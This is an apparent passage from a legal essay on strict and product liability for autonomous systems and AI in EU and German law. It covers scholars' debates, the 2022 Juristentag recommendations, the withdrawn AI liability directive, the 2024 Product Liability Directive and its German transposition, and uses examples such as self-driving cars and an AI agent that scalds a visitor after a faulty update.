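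Wagner (2023), in *Produkthaftung für das digitale Zeitalter*, reports that Zech's supplement interprets Article 11 of the Parliament's draft as letting the draft's liability rules apply alongside product liability. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at Humboldt University in Berlin, had read the article as making the Product Liability Directive exclusive. His interpretation matches the broad reading of the draft's exception for producers, whereas Zech's would probably keep a carmaker strictly liable for cars it updates itself. Wagner concedes that the wording was unclear and the question disputed.

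### What the congress recommended

Three speakers addressed the civil law section: Renata Jungo Brüngger, a lawyer and company board member from Stuttgart, and the professors Ina Ebert, from Munich and Kiel, and Thomas Riehm, from Passau. The Deutscher Juristentag printed each speaker's theses separately from the resolutions, so the theses are not the congress's position. Koster does not attribute any resolution to a particular speaker or give vote counts. Before the congress, Zech had listed an article by Riehm and Meier among the works favouring strict liability for users or operators. His list of works favouring strict liability for producers includes work by Gerald Spindler, a member of the EU's expert group. German scholars therefore already disagreed about who should be strictly liable before the Parliament voted.

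The section recommended that the courts develop the producer's liability in tort, which German law bases on fault, through two presumptions that the producer could rebut. If a digital autonomous system has caused harm, a court should presume that the system was defective and that the producer had therefore breached its duty of care. If a defect is established, the court should presume that it caused the victim's injury. The section also asked the EU to clarify that the Product Liability Directive covers software, and to extend liability for digital products to defects that nobody could have discovered when the product came onto the market (development risks).

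The first presumption would achieve much of what strict liability is meant to achieve for the pedestrian whose foot was run over by a delivery robot. She would have to show that the robot injured her, and the producer would have to explain why the robot was not defective. If the software were too opaque for anyone to explain the accident, the producer would lose. But a producer with good records could still win, and the pedestrian would then need a claim against someone else.

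According to Wagner, the congress section favoured tighter liability for both producers and users and rejected making the AI system itself a legal person. He does not specify whether "tighter" means strict liability for users or only a reversed burden of proof. His summary, like Zech's essay, divides the responsible parties into producers and users, with no separate backend operator. Koster records that Wagner, who had chaired the section, called its resolutions astonishingly progressive by the congress's standards. But in his article a few months later, Wagner disagreed with the decision to target both producers and users.

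### Wagner's case for targeting the producer

Wagner bases his argument on who can still influence the machine. Like the expert group, he stresses that the person in a self-driving car no longer determines its speed or direction. He expects that producers will even have to prevent passengers from interfering, because allowing it would be too dangerous. The producer has programmed the system, usually keeps some control through updates, and can make the whole range of products safer over time. Wagner concludes that the law should give the producer a financial incentive to do so.

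Wagner sees no point in making the frontend operator strictly liable, because a person who cannot prevent harm by taking more care should not have to pay for it, and one who has been careless is already liable for fault. He also rejects legal personhood for AI systems, because the producer or the operator would still have to supply the system's capital or pay its insurance premiums. Holding them liable directly is simpler and avoids leaving victims with losses above the system's capital or insurance cover.

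Wagner acknowledges that an owner can reduce accidents by using the machine less, which is the effect Zech values in strict liability. But he thinks the producer can achieve the same effect through its prices. Suppose self-driving cars cause two cents of harm per kilometre on average. One owner travels 5,000 kilometres a year and another 45,000, so their cars cause EUR 100 and EUR 900 of expected harm. A producer that must pay for this harm could charge two cents per kilometre. Each owner would then pay for the risk of their own journeys and would have a reason to use the car less.

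This undermines the expert group's point that the owner should be liable because the owner decides when and where to travel. The producer does not need to make that decision if it can put a price on it. But a charge per kilometre is crude, because it does not distinguish an empty motorway from a crowded school street unless the producer also tracks where the car goes.

### Whether the backend operator is a producer by another name

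In Wagner's view, the Parliament had essentially extended a modified version of German keeper liability to all high-risk digital systems. The frontend operator roughly corresponded to the keeper, and the backend operator would usually have been the producer. He therefore largely treated the backend operator as the producer and opposed strict liability for the frontend operator.

Wagner's reasons do not count against strict liability for the backend operator. He objects to burdening people who have lost control, but the backend operator is liable because it has control. His solution through prices also seems to require a backend operator. To charge by the kilometre, a producer must stay connected to the car after the sale, and the expert group had listed charges based on use among the ways a backend operator benefits. A producer that sells a robot outright and has no further connection to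 it can only add the average cost of accidents to the price. In the example, both owners would then pay EUR 500 a year, and neither would save money by travelling less.

Under product liability, producers also pay for only part of the harm their cars cause. A producer does not bear the share of the two cents per kilometre that comes from accidents without a provable defect, so it has no reason to charge for that share. The congress's presumption of a defect would narrow this gap, and strict liability for the backend operator would close it. Wagner's argument about incentives is therefore a strong reason to hold the producer liable rather than the owner, but a weaker reason to prefer product liability to strict liability.

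Wagner has more difficulty accommodating independent backend operators. A firm that supplies map data to another company's robots has some of the control he considers decisive, but it did not make the robots, and the 1985 directive might not cover it. He welcomed the Commission's 2022 proposal to extend product liability to software and some digital services, which could cover some of these firms.

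Wagner's case against frontend liability also has limited practical effect for cars in Germany. Some scholars had argued that the keeper's strict liability did not apply to fully autonomous cars, because it presupposed a driver who could influence the car. Wagner accepts that, since a 2021 reform of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper's liability clearly extends to them. The keeper of a self-driving car in Germany is therefore strictly liable whether or not the EU adopts the term "frontend operator". Wagner's objection matters more for machines that no strict liability statute covers, such as delivery robots too slow for the Road Traffic Act.

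### The state justice ministers and the Austrian congress

Germany's state justice ministers, meeting as the Justizministerkonferenz, welcomed the fact that the Commission's 2022 proposals contained no new liability without fault or defect for producers and operators of AI systems. They also approved of the proposals for leaving the foundations of national liability law untouched.

The ministers relied on a report by their joint working group, the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ ("digital restart"), which had already examined robots and the law in April 2019. The group reviewed existing strict liability and product liability in Germany before turning to the Commission's proposals, and saw no need for new strict liability. A January 2023 summary for the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag (2023), a congress on road traffic law, describes the position more narrowly, stating that the group saw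 no need for general strict liability covering the producers and operators of all autonomous systems.

On that narrower version, the working group differed from the EU's expert group mainly over machines such as heavy delivery robots in public streets, for which the experts wanted a new rule. The ministers' concern for the foundations of national law is more a reason to leave the matter to Germany than to deny the robot's victim a claim. The ministers reject new operator liability altogether, so the number of operators does not matter to them. The car's keeper would remain liable under existing law.

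By contrast, a proposal at the 22nd Austrian Juristentag, the Austrian counterpart of the German congress, called for a general clause on strict liability, a single provision for dangerous activities or things in place of separate statutes for railways, cars and so on. This would be a smaller step in Austria than in Germany, because Austrian courts can already extend strict liability by analogy. A new kind of robot could fall under such a clause as soon as it appeared, without first being added to a list like the Parliament's empty annex. But firms and insurers could not be sure that a machine was dangerous enough to be covered until a court had ruled on it. Zech wanted clearly defined systems for this reason. A general clause could be adopted with or without the split between frontend and backend operators, because it must still specify who is liable for the danger it describes.

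## EU law without the two operators (2022 to December 2026)

The Commission answered the Parliament on 28 September 2022 with two proposals, neither of which distinguished between frontend and backend operators. One, an AI liability directive, would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. The other revised the 1985 Product Liability Directive. The Commission left strict liability for operators to a later review, which never happened because the Commission withdrew the AI liability directive in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024, and it makes many firms that the Parliament would have called backend operators liable as manufacturers.

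### Help with proof instead of strict liability

Under the AI liability directive, a victim would still have had to show that someone was at fault. The changes concerned evidence, according to the explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Richtlinie über KI-Haftung* (2022), the German version of the proposal. If a claim was plausible, a court could order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose its records. If a defendant refused, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care. Once the victim had established fault, the court could also presume that this fault had led to the system's harmful output, if that was likely in the circumstances. The defendant could rebut both presumptions.

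The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) illustrates this with a company that runs an autonomous cleaning robot. Suppose the company uses the robot in poor light, against the instructions, and the robot hits a passer-by. She can prove the misuse, but she cannot prove that the robot misjudged its path because of the poor light rather than flawed training data or a missing update. The court would presume that the misuse was the cause, and the company could rebut this by proving that somebody had pushed the robot. If the company had followed every instruction and taken proper care, the presumption would not help her, because there would be no fault to connect to the accident.

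The Parliament had wanted courts to presume the fault itself. The Commission thought this would depart too far from national law and would put victims of AI in a better position than victims of other technologies. It also noted that 54 of the 86 businesses that responded on this point in its consultation opposed the idea. The presumption of causation would have applied to private users only if they had substantially interfered with the system's operating conditions, or had failed to set those conditions when they should and could have done so, so it would rarely have applied to the private owner of a self-driving car.

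### Why the Commission put off operator liability

The Commission considered strict liability, but with one operator instead of two. The professional who controls the operation of a highly autonomous system would have been liable, and a court could have presumed that this was whoever had registered the machine or service. Consumers would have been exempt because they have little influence on how such systems behave. Wagner later made a similar argument against frontend liability.

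Firms in the background came under the other proposal, the revised product liability directive, which was to cover anyone who produced software or provided digital services that a product needed to work. A company that built self-driving cars and ran them as a fleet could have been liable both as producer and as operator. The European Commission saw no inconsistency in this, since national laws already allowed it. Its option therefore avoided the dispute over whether the Parliament's exception for producers freed a backend operator from strict liability.

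The main reason for waiting was uncertainty about the machines. Most of those that might justify strict liability, because they could injure members of the public, were not yet on the market. The Commission doubted that it could describe them precisely enough for a list, and it did not know how much control each person involved would have over the risk. Insurers complained that they had no accident data. Easier proof might also be enough, which would make strict liability disproportionate. The Commission added in the explanatory memorandum that national legal traditions differed.

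Cost does not seem to have been decisive. The European Commission estimated that easier proof alone would add EUR 5.4 million to EUR 16.1 million a year to liability insurance premiums in the EU. Adding strict liability and compulsory insurance would bring the increase to between EUR 12.4 million and EUR 37.6 million. Even the highest figure was less than 0.1% of total premiums, which exceeded EUR 42 billion. The option with strict liability scored 21 points against 24 for the others, because it scored one point lower on each of legal certainty, coherence and proportionality.

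Business opposition mattered too. In the consultation, 68 of 88 citizens favoured fully harmonised strict liability, while 35 of 84 businesses opposed it. More of the businesses, 59 of the 84, opposed strict liability under minimum rules that member states could exceed, which was the form the Commission preferred.

The uncertainty was a good reason not to guess at future machines, but a weaker one for leaving out autonomous vehicles and drones, which the Commission itself named as candidates. The Commission could have listed those two and added others later. Its best answer was that almost all member states already had strict liability for cars, so an EU rule on cars would have changed little.

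### The withdrawal of the AI liability directive

The Commission planned to assess the need for strict liability five years after the directive entered into force, according to SCL's *European Commission proposes new liability rules for products and AI*. The directive never became law, but in July 2024 the Commission sent the Parliament and the Council a version adapted to the final AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that this version increased the responsibility of companies deploying AI systems. Voss, again the rapporteur, worried about overlap with the new product liability rules but thought those rules left enough gaps to justify continuing work on the directive.

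On 21 January 2025, Voss presented a timetable for adopting the directive by February 2026, and a six-week consultation opened on 3 February, according to Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025). On 11 February, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme. It confirmed the decision on 16 July and published the notice on 6 October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025). The Commission said it was withdrawing the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and that it would consider whether to make a new proposal or try a different approach.

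This reason had some basis. The Parliament's Internal Market Committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary and had urged the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting it (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). The announcement also followed a summit in Paris at which the US Vice President, JD Vance, had criticised the EU's approach to AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but adds that the proposal's prospects were not good even before the summit.

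The European consumer organisation BEUC regretted the decision in *EU Commission work plan scraps key consumer-relevant files* (2025). ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports that critics called it a "strategic mistake", while some in industry hoped for less fragmented rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, argued that the directive would have fragmented the rules across member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025).

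Virkkunen's argument is hard to reconcile with the Commission's 2022 case for the proposal, which warned that without EU rules, businesses would face 27 different liability regimes. A directive leaves each country to write its own statute, but withdrawing the proposal left all 27 regimes as they were. Her argument supports a regulation better than it supports withdrawal, because a regulation applies directly in every member state. The Parliament had asked for one in 2020.

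### The backend operator as manufacturer

The Parliament and the Council adopted the new product liability law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, in October 2024. It treats all software as a product, whether the software comes on a device or runs in the cloud, which settles the old dispute about software supplied without a physical object. A firm that develops an AI system is therefore a manufacturer. Slides by BVMed (2026), a German medical technology association, list operating systems, firmware, applications and AI systems as products under the German bill, but not source code or content such as e-books.

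The directive also covers "related services", which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. Such a service counts as a component of the product, and whoever makes a defective component is liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product. An independent firm that supplies live map data to a self-driving car can therefore be liable if the carmaker provided the service itself or agreed to its use.

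The biggest change for firms that update products concerns the time after the sale. Under the 1985 directive, a court asked whether the product was safe enough when it came onto the market. Under the new one, if the manufacturer keeps control of the product, the court looks at the moment when that control ends. The German justice ministry's draft largely repeats the directive's definition of control. As quoted in the Deutscher Anwaltverein's *Stellungnahme zum BMJV-Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), an opinion from the German Bar Association, a manufacturer has control in either of two situations:

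- The manufacturer, or a third party with its consent, supplies a component or an update, or modifies the product.
- The manufacturer is able to supply updates, either itself or through a third party.

The second situation goes beyond the Parliament's definition of a backend operator, because a carmaker that could send a safety update but never does still has control. Januschewsky (2026) therefore warns software makers in *Neue Produkthaftung* that they can be liable for faulty updates and for missing security updates.

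The Deutscher Anwaltverein wanted the statute to make clear that the later date applies only to the parts the manufacturer still controls, meaning the software and not the hardware. Otherwise, a carmaker that updates the navigation system might have its liability for a mechanical part judged by the safety standards of a much later year.

Under the directive, a manufacturer's control over its product extends the time during which it must keep the product free of defects, but control is not itself a reason for liability, as it was in the expert group's scheme. The manufacturer is liable only if the product is defective. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian in sudden dense fog, although its software is as safe as anyone is entitled to expect, the manufacturer owes her nothing under the directive, whereas a strictly liable backend operator would have had to pay.

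The directive makes defects easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence that it had to disclose, if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The Deutscher Juristentag had recommended a broader presumption in 2022.

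A frontend operator who is not also a manufacturer falls outside the directive. National law still determines whether a shop is liable for its delivery robot, and on what conditions. The directive protects only natural persons. It covers injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. Unlike the 1985 directive, it does not let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability.

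### The start date and the German statute

The new German rules apply to products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026, according to PwC Deutschland's *Einführung der Produkthaftung für Software* (2026). The Bundestag held its first reading of the government's bill on 4 March 2026 and scheduled the final vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). It passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). On 1 December, Nicolas wrote in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) that the new rules were due on 9 December.

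A car sold in November 2026 stays under the old law, even if its manufacturer updates it for years. An update that changes the car substantially may bring it under the new law, but courts have yet to decide which changes count as substantial.

Austria was late in transposing the directive. Januschewsky noted on 4 December that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, although consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November. Because an EU directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties, a person injured in Austria may have to rely on the old statute until the directive is transposed. The courts must interpret that statute in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording permits.

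### Provider and deployer are not the same pair

The AI Act also distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

These roles only partly overlap with the two operators. A firm can be a provider without supporting its system after the sale, but a backend operator must have a continuing role. A supplier of map data may be a backend operator without being the provider of the car's AI system. Among frontend operators, a taxi company can be a deployer, but a family that uses its own self-driving car for shopping cannot.

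The Act also uses the word "operator", but as an umbrella term for providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. An importer that has never run an AI system is an operator under the Act, but would not have been one in the expert group's sense.

The Act assigns regulatory duties by role. For instance, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks and keep technical documentation, while deployers must follow the instructions and arrange human oversight. A breach does not in itself entitle an injured person to damages, but it may help them prove a defect or fault under other laws. This help is limited for cars, because the EU regulates their safety mainly through its vehicle approval rules and most of the Act's duties do not apply to them directly.

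### The self-driving car under current law

The three pedestrians from the earlier example lost EUR 3 million between them. Suppose the accident happens in Germany, all their losses result from bodily injury, and the car came onto the market after the new rules took effect.

The car's owner is strictly liable as its keeper under the Road Traffic Act, and the pedestrians can claim directly from the owner's motor insurer. For accidents caused by autonomous driving, the Act limits the keeper's liability for death and injury to EUR 10 million per accident, so the pedestrians receive the full EUR 3 million rather than the EUR 2 million calculated earlier under the Parliament's draft.

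The insurer can then try to recover the money. If a faulty update caused the accident, the carmaker is liable. If the fault lay in the live map data, the carmaker and the map supplier may be jointly and severally liable. If nobody can establish a defect, even with the presumptions, the insurer bears the whole EUR 3 million and motorists pay for it through their premiums. The software firm's 80% share of the control in the example makes no difference.

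Victims of car accidents in Germany therefore lose little without EU operator liability. But German law has no rule that divides the cost according to control when the software works as well as anyone can expect and still causes an accident.

### A company using an AI agent

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are a harder case because there is no keeper. For example, a property manager might use an agent to control the hot water in a block of flats. An outside supplier provides the agent's model and updates it one night. The next morning, the agent sets the water far too hot and scalds a visitor. In the Parliament's terms, the property manager is the frontend operator, and the model supplier is a backend operator if it also provides data and essential support.

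The visitor's best claim is probably for product liability. If the property manager bought a finished agent, its maker is liable if the agent was defective, and so is the model supplier if the model was the defective component. The update does not free them from liability, because it was within their control. If the property manager built its own agent on the supplier's model, it may be a manufacturer too, since the directive includes people who develop a product for their own use. Many companies that think of themselves only as users of AI could therefore be liable.

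If the property manager only used the agent, the manager is liable under German law only if it was at fault. It will normally escape liability if it chose a suitable agent, set a temperature limit and checked that the limit worked. The visitor has to prove that the manager failed to do so. The withdrawn directive could have helped her link that failure to the scalding, but only after she had proved the failure. The Parliament's draft would have required the manager to prove that it had been careful.

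If the agent instead cancels a delivery to a shop on the ground floor and the shop loses a day's sales, the new directive does not apply. German tort law rarely compensates purely financial losses caused by carelessness, so the shop would need to rely on a contract. But if the agent deletes a resident's family photographs, the resident may have a product liability claim for lost data.

### Attempts to revive strict liability

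In a September 2024 study for the European Parliament's research service, Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Frankfurt (Oder), reviewed the Commission's impact assessment and criticised it for not examining strict liability thoroughly enough. He recommended replacing the proposed AI liability directive with a regulation on liability for software in general, and discussed combining fault-based and strict liability. His main concern was which systems the law should cover, and his recommendations do not depend on distinguishing frontend from backend operators.

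Andrea Bertolini went further in a July 2025 study for the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, published after the Commission had announced the withdrawal. He proposed strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single responsible operator. This is closer to the expert group's wish for one liable person than to the Parliament's joint liability of frontend and backend operators. The scalded visitor would not have to work out who had caused the error, provided the law made clear whom to sue.

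Much would depend on how a new law defined "high-risk". A law that used the AI Act's categories would cover software for screening job applicants, which seldom causes physical injury. It could also miss some machines that do cause such injury, since the European Commission pointed out in 2022 that the Act's high-risk requirements did not cover autonomous drones. The expert group's test, based on how often and how severely a technology is likely to cause harm, suits strict liability better.

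The Commission appears not to have made a new proposal on AI liability by December 2026. Member states can still make operators strictly liable under their own laws, because the 2024 directive harmonises only liability for defects. Germany seems unlikely to do so soon, since its state justice ministers have rejected new operator liability.
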